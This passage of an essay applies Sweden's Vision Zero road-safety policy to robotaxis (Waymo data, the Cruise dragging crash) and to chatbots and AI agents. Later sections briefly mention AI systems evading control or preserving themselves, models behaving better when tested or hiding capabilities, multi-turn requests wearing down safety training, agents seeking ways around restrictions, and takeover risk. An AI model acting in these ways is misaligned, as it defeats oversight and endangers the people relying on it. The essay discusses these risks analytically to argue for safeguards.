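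The model has since influenced IEEE 2846, a 2022 engineering standard on what automated vehicles should assume about other road users. But no country has made all cars comply with the model, so the condition for Mobileye's 99% estimate has never been met. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, says ordinary emergency braking cuts rear-end crashes by about 50%, though Waymo has its own interest in making driver assistance look limited. That figure is for the older technology, so it neither confirms nor refutes Mobileye's estimate.

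### What robotaxi crash data can show

Waymo has by far the most driverless mileage in the United States and is the only company there to publish it. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault. Its published rates imply these approximate counts:

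| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| An airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | −82% |

An independent study by IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, supports the general finding. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and excludes scrapes that a human driver would not normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, however, they had only 35% fewer crashes, and in Austin they had 4% more, though the Austin sample was small.

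These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on the city streets where they drive. They are weak evidence about safety on motorways, which Waymo leaves out of its comparison, or in snow, which its cities hardly get. Zipper reports other doubts. The software changes often, so results from older miles may not apply to the current version, and outsiders don't know how much remote staff contribute. In California the cars are empty for about half their miles, which leaves fewer people inside to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by a similar amount.

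Robotaxis could also increase total driving. In Zipper's example, cars that are 20% safer but raise total mileage by 30% would cause 4% more crashes (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). With Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile, robotaxis would have to drive more than five times as far as the human drivers they replaced to cause as many injury crashes.

There is not yet enough data to tell whether robotaxis prevent deaths. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) reports two deaths in 200 million Waymo miles by February 2026. American drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles, or 2.5 over the same distance. With so few deaths, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from about a tenth of the human rate to nearly three times it. Waymo's streets are also slower than the average American road, which makes its cars look safer in this comparison. The counting method makes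 them look more dangerous, because Waymo's count includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, even if another driver caused it, while the human average spreads each death over the miles of every vehicle involved.

A company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars kill fewer people per mile than average drivers do. To show that they kill a tenth as many, it would need 2.4 billion such miles. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to judge deaths separately.

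### How safe is safe enough

Some writers would deploy automated vehicles widely as soon as they are safer than human drivers. In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Frazier and Thierer (2026) blame Congress for failing to pass two bills in 2017 that would have made deployment easier. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, and Frazier and Thierer speak of an "invisible graveyard" of people whom excessive caution failed to save. They concede that opponents of the bills did not cause all those deaths. The bills could probably have prevented very few of them, because Waymo did not open its driverless service to the public until 2020. At the average death rate for human drivers, all of Waymo's driving up to June 2026 would have involved only three or four deaths.

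The argument that delaying automated vehicles leads to more deaths is stronger when applied to the future. In 2017 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, modelled thirty years of deployment and found that releasing cars when they are somewhat better than human drivers saves more lives than waiting until they are 75% or 90% better. Hansson and colleagues likewise warn that low tolerance for driverless crashes may delay systems that would substantially reduce risk. Belin, one of Hansson's two co-authors, worked on Vision Zero from the start, so people committed to the policy evidently don't have to oppose early deployment.

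In June 2026 Families for Safe Streets, an organisation of people injured or bereaved by crashes, proposed the "Gain & Guard Rule" in *Safety First, Always*. Before full commercial deployment, a company would have to show that its cars' rates of death, injury and crashes were at least ten times lower than those of human drivers, on average across everywhere the cars may operate. The rates also could not exceed those of human drivers in any one setting, such as a type of road or weather.

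The floor matters because a car can have a low average crash rate and still be dangerous in some settings. Suppose human drivers crash equally often in easy conditions and on rainy nights. A robotaxi does 95% of its driving in easy conditions, where it crashes 98% less often than they do, and 5% on rainy nights, where it crashes 50% more often. Its overall crash rate is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.094 of the human rate. That passes the tenfold test, but a pedestrian on a rainy night would be safer around human drivers.

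Marco Conner, who helped develop the rule, compares the "safer than humans" standard to judging a seat belt by whether it works as well as no belt. In *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, Conner (2026) cites Vision Zero and the Safe System approach as the reason the requirement should eventually rise to 100 times safer than people. Companies could still run early supervised pilots at lower thresholds, such as two or four times safer. Conner and supporters of the "safer than humans" standard therefore disagree mainly about when a company may expand.

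Miller (2026), who contributed to the framework and supports it, argues in *Ten Times Safer* that the threshold is reasonable because Waymo already meets it. Waymo meets it only for serious injuries. Its 95% reduction in those is nearly twentyfold, but its 82% reduction in all injury crashes is less than sixfold, and the rule as written requires a tenfold reduction in both. Applied strictly, the rule would keep the safest operator out of full deployment, and the argument from delay is strongest in that case.

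Miller's own objection to the floor is that deaths are too rare to measure in each setting, a problem that gets worse as cars get safer. Even for ordinary crashes, a regulator could not tell whether the 4% excess in Austin was a real danger or bad luck. Miller would judge each setting by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and unlawful driving, and have regulators agree in advance on the minimum amount of data. This makes the floor usable, although a very narrow setting would still yield few events.

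Vision Zero rules out the human death rate as a permanent standard but allows temporary compromises, so it does not settle which threshold is right. It is clearest about what designers must do after something has gone wrong.

### Cruise and the crashes that followed

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi, operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, braked but ran her over. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car began to pull over and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise then filed a crash report that left out the dragging. The company lost its operating permit, its chief executive resigned, and it paid a fine and settled with the victim, who survived, for roughly $10 million. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

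These consequences dealt thoroughly with blame, but they did not require other companies to change anything. Eight months after the crash, Bauranov reports, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier and tried to pull over with the barrier hooked onto it, scraping five parked vehicles. Federal records since then include robotaxis that kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets. These cases show that robotaxis continued to drive on after collisions even after Cruise shut down, but Bauranov gives no rate, so they don't show that the behaviour is common.

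The Swedish rule requires designers to take further action when road users fail, but the police should still have pursued the driver who fled. Cruise needed to make its cars stay still after hitting a person until the software or a remote operator knew where that person was. A stationary car can itself be a hazard, as when many Waymo cars froze at San Francisco intersections during a power cut in December 2025. Vision Zero's focus on severe harm helps designers decide whether a car should stay still or move. On a slow city street, a blocked lane or a low-speed bump from behind is better than dragging someone, though on a motorway stopping could be deadlier. Cruise also had to report the dragging, since a regulator cannot respond to a danger it doesn't know about.

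After Cruise's crash revealed the danger, every operator, including Waymo, should have tested whether its cars would move off without identifying what they had hit. Waymo could fairly say that detecting a person under the car and detecting a barrier at its front are different technical problems, but one rule about how a car behaves after a collision can cover both. Fixing a known fault can also take more than one attempt. *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) notes that some problems have persisted after a software fix.

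The regulator's task was to require every company to correct the problem that one company's crash had revealed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall of vehicles that share a defective design, but Bauranov explains that it cannot order every operator to correct an unsafe behaviour. The aviation regulator can, and leaves each airline to show how it has fixed the problem. Bauranov wants Congress to give NHTSA the same power, along with reports of near misses, and proposes replacing the goal of zero crashes with "zero repeats". This is close to the Swedish rule, which also tolerates minor crashes and requires action after a failure. The Swedish definition of system designers includes legislators, so NHTSA's lack of this power is also a failure, which Congress is responsible for correcting.

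## What carries over to general-purpose AI

Vision Zero applies to robotaxis with few changes because they drive on roads, but chatbots and AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer have no speed to limit. Conner's proposal for driverless cars cites Vision Zero by name, whereas many arguments about general-purpose AI reach similar conclusions from other starting points. These arguments can't be credited to Vision Zero, but they help show which of its principles depend on roads.

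### Nader, system safety and seat belts

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that the AI industry mistakes good scores for safety. AUC is a common measure of how accurately a model classifies things. The paper draws on the American campaigner Ralph Nader, whose 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked carmakers for blaming crashes on reckless drivers. Its main source is *system safety*, the engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system of people, organisations and technology, in which harm can occur even when every component works as specified. In one of the paper's examples, an American healthcare model used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients spent less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and predicting costs more accurately would not have helped.

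Kroll and colleagues also examine why designers fail, a question that Vision Zero's three rules do not cover. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly that launching in the cold was dangerous. NASA already had the duty to prevent the accident, but it and its contractor were under pressure to launch. Giving AI companies the same duty will achieve little if their staff cannot stop a release.

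In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. Leveson argues that operators' errors are a product of their environment, so reducing them requires changing that environment. Dobbe applies her ideas to a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla stressed that drivers had to stay engaged, but federal investigators found that the design let them disengage for long periods and that the system could not recognise a crossing lorry. Dobbe concludes that Tesla should either enable the system to detect such lorries or restrict it to places where missing one isn't dangerous. The Swedish rule that designers must act when users fail leads to the same conclusion.

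California's 2025 report on frontier AI policy cites the history of seat belts, which only partly supports making designers responsible for safety. American carmakers had to install belts from 1968, but most people did not wear them until after states began to require it in 1984. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) goes further, arguing that cars became truly safe only when society also insisted on trained drivers, and that people likewise need to learn not to trust AI blindly. But design can make roads much safer without better driving. On Sweden's 2+1 roads, cable barriers nearly eliminated deaths even though crashes became more common. Training can still help AI users, since someone who knows that chatbots invent references can check them, but designers should not rely on everyone doing so.

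### Giving developers the duty also gives them power

Hedlund (2022), in *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation*, asks who should have the task of preventing harm. An actor might be given it because they contributed to the harm, benefit from the technology, or are in a position to act. The European Commission used the last reason in 2020, when it wrote that each obligation should fall on whoever is "best placed" to address the risk. For risks that arise during development, that means developers. Sweden gives road authorities the task of preventing harm because they, too, are in a position to act.

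Hedlund warns that requiring developers to build ethical values into AI can strengthen companies that are already powerful. Developers also gain influence over which values to build in. A Swedish road authority has less of this power, because parliament decided that the harms to eliminate were death and serious injury. Legislators could do the same for AI by naming the harms and leaving developers to choose the means. That is easiest for physical injury and much harder for something like political bias, where people disagree about what counts as harm. Hedlund also found that competitiveness was the primary value in the EU's process, whereas Vision Zero was meant to stop governments from trading lives for economic gains.

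The EU has since gone further than Sweden in one respect, by writing designers' duties into law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to test and evaluate many systems. But an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University points out that the Act largely leaves this to the developers, without outside involvement. Companies may lack the independence and expertise to judge harms that occur far from their offices.

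### Character.AI and the deaths of minors

Character.AI let people talk to invented characters played by a language model. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of talking to these characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that the product had made him emotionally dependent and failed to respond properly when he talked about suicide. Other families also sued, including the parents of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta, who died in Colorado.

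In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including the claim that the product's design was defective. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the design had caused Sewell's death. In January 2026 the company and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle with several families, including Garcia's, before the question went to trial.

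A court must answer that question before it can assign blame, but prevention doesn't depend on the answer. Character.AI could foresee that some teenagers using its characters would be lonely or in distress, and that some would mention suicide. It could not reasonably expect a child in crisis to use the product with good judgement, and its terms of service could not remove the need to plan for such use. The Knight essay notes that carmakers must allow for "ordinary abuse" even when a contract forbids it.

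Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation*, place responsibility first on makers and regulators, because companies design chatbots to win people's trust. They propose several measures:

- time limits on conversations and daily caps on use
- no memory of past conversations
- no simulated empathy
- blocking or redirecting risky topics such as self-harm
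- regular reminders that the chatbot is not a person or a therapist

Unlike a reminder, a time limit works even if a distressed person ignores it. Time limits may also help because, as the Knight essay reports, long conversations can wear down a model's safety training. But ending a conversation abruptly could harm someone in crisis, and blocking the topic of suicide could leave that person with nobody to talk to. Dignum and colleagues concede that users may find workarounds or switch to services without safeguards. Regulators therefore need to test each measure, as Swedish researchers tested cable barriers. In November 2025 Character.AI went further than any item on this list and barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. The effectiveness of this design change depends on how well the company can tell who is under 18.

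A literal copy of Vision Zero would leave out suicides, because Sweden does not count them as road deaths. The policy assumes that people want to arrive alive. But designers can prevent some suicides too, for example by putting high barriers on bridges. Sweden's separate goal of zero suicides achieved little by itself, so the lesson for chatbots is to look for specific measures that work.

### When an AI agent makes the mistake

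Road designers build the system in which drivers make mistakes, but the designers of an AI agent also build the agent that makes them. For example, an agent asked to tidy a company's customer database might delete records the company needs. Treating the agent as a fallible road user makes sense if this means expecting it to make mistakes. Lie and colleagues did the same for automated cars when they wrote of "failing machines".

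Giving the agent a share of the blame makes no sense. An article on AIhub warns that blaming a failure on a system's "autonomous nature" distracts from human decisions about its training, permissions and deployment. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an automation expert who had worked at the American highway safety agency similarly argues that automating cars moves human error from the driver to the people who write the software, rather than removing it.

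In the database example, the developer should make the agent less likely to delete things nobody asked it to delete. The company decides whether the agent can delete anything and whether there is a backup. The developer and the company are both system designers in the Swedish sense, while the employee who typed the request is closer to an ordinary road user.

Companies often ask an employee to approve an AI agent's actions, but this can end up only providing someone to blame. Kroll and colleagues use the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure, whether or not they could have prevented it. After an Uber test car killed a woman in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to identify the victim. People who only supervise automation tend to lose concentration, so they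 make poor backups.

Dobbe gives four conditions that any controller, human or automatic, must meet. It must have a goal that includes the safety limits, be able to affect the system, be able to observe it, and have an adequate model of how it works. These conditions can be used to check whether human approval is real. An employee who approves 300 agent actions a day may know the goal and have a button that stops the agent. But if the screen shows only "clean up old records", the employee cannot see which records will be deleted. The company then has to show the list or make the deletion reversible. Telling the employee to be more careful would repeat the old mistake in road safety of relying on road users to be careful.

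Unlike a driver, an agent could also fail by preventing its designers from correcting the system. In *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, McLean, King and colleagues (2023) imagined a general AI that manages all the roads of an Australian state in about 2050. They mapped how information would pass between its tasks and between the people and machines involved, then considered what could go wrong if each link failed. They identified 363 risks, including that the system would remove itself from human control or act to preserve itself. The number depends on how detailed their map was, and it doesn't show how likely any of these failures is. Vision Zero requires designers to act again after a failure, so it assumes that they will still be able to. For a capable agent, preserving that ability has to be a separate safety requirement.

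### AI has no known safe speed

The engineering behind Vision Zero works because the human body tolerates a roughly known amount of force. If a car protects its occupants in a crash at 64 km/h, it will usually protect them in the same crash at 40 km/h, so one severe test covers many milder cases. General-purpose AI has no known measure of severity that works this way. A chatbot may refuse a blunt request for dangerous instructions and then give them to someone who asks politely over twenty messages. Nobody can rank all possible conversations by severity, test the worst one and infer that the rest are safe.

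*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) adds that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet. Unlike a cable barrier, which stops a car the same way whether or not engineers are watching, a model that recognises a test may also behave better in it or hide what it can do.

*Chatbots*, a blog post by the software engineer Jeffrey Snover, concludes that nobody can make a general-purpose chatbot safe. Such a chatbot is meant to answer whatever anyone asks, so developers face an endless list of possible harms and can only patch them one at a time. Snover would instead build each chatbot for a single purpose. A banking chatbot, for example, could reject any question or answer that wasn't about banking. One reader objected that explaining why a bank refused a loan may require law, economics and ethics, so it is hard to define which questions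 are about banking.

Snover's proposal would reduce risk, but "impossible" is too strong. Road engineers cannot list every mistake a driver might make either, so they limit the damage. AI developers can limit some of the damage by restricting what an agent can do. An agent with read-only access cannot delete a database, however badly it misunderstands its instructions, and one with a spending cap of $50 cannot lose $50,000. These restrictions make some tasks slower, as a low speed limit does, and others impossible.

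Such limits are weaker for AI than for cars in two ways. They control an agent's direct actions but not what people do with its words, so they would not have protected a teenager talking to a chatbot. A capable agent might also look for a way around them, which a car skidding into a cable barrier does not do. Developers therefore have to test the limits against an agent that is trying to escape them, and keep monitoring agents in use.

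### What zero means when one failure is final

Road authorities can learn from each death, but Häggström is concerned with a loss that would leave nobody to learn from it. He argues that companies may build AI far more capable than humans before they know how to give it goals compatible with human welfare, and that such a system could take control or kill everyone. He cites the first nuclear test, in 1945, as a precedent. Physicists had judged it very unlikely that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but their report called for further work, and the test went ahead anyway. The physicists could at least calculate the danger from fairly well understood physics, while no comparable theory exists for AI.

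A goal of zero catastrophes gives little guidance for general-purpose AI, because the count stays at zero until it is too late. A record of 100 AI releases without a catastrophe is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk of almost 3% per release. Nobody would be left to record an extinction, so the record will never include one. The goal has to concern the probability of catastrophe, and Häggström accepts that this cannot be zero. He would not object to a risk of 10⁻³⁰, since even crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global disaster.

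It is much harder to say where the limit should be. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people corresponds to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström gives that figure serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept in return for AI's benefits their "Faust parameter", and has put his own at 2%.

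Häggström's most useful warning is against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every release carries its own 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* of them is

0.98ⁿ

which falls below one half at the 35th release. To keep the total risk of 35 releases to 2%, each would have to stay below about 0.06%. A regulator therefore needs a limit for all companies and models together, much as Sweden counts deaths on the whole road network.

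Vision Zero allows temporary compromises on safety because of cost. These are grim but tolerable on roads, because an authority that postpones a barrier can still build it after the next death. An irreversible AI catastrophe may leave no chance to correct the compromise, so Häggström wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages, though this is a personal judgement and he grants that others may contest it. He also thinks that existing tests cannot show that the risk is small, so his standard would in practice stop the most advanced development, an outcome he favours.

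Kroll and colleagues reject this focus. They refuse to treat AI as "a disaster in itself" or to start from hypothetical future inventions, especially when this draws attention away from how harm arises in real systems. EU policy took a similar course. Hedlund reports that in 2017 the Commission set aside "speculative" issues in favour of concrete problems, and that AI with general human-level abilities then gradually disappeared from the process. A practical advantage of this approach is that regulators can investigate a death linked to a chatbot and check whether a design change helps, which is how road safety improved, whereas nobody can study an extinction this way.

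But lack of data is a poor reason to ignore a danger, as Kroll and colleagues' own best example shows. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch were right, though they had no earlier shuttle disaster to cite. The organisational failures that Kroll and colleagues describe, such as rushed work and suppressed bad news, would also make a catastrophe more likely. Häggström likewise blames competition and market incentives for the companies' willingness to take the risk. A developer that gave its safety staff the power to stop a release would be following both arguments. If those staff found no specific fault but could not show that the model was safe, Häggström would still hold it back, and Kroll and colleagues would disagree.
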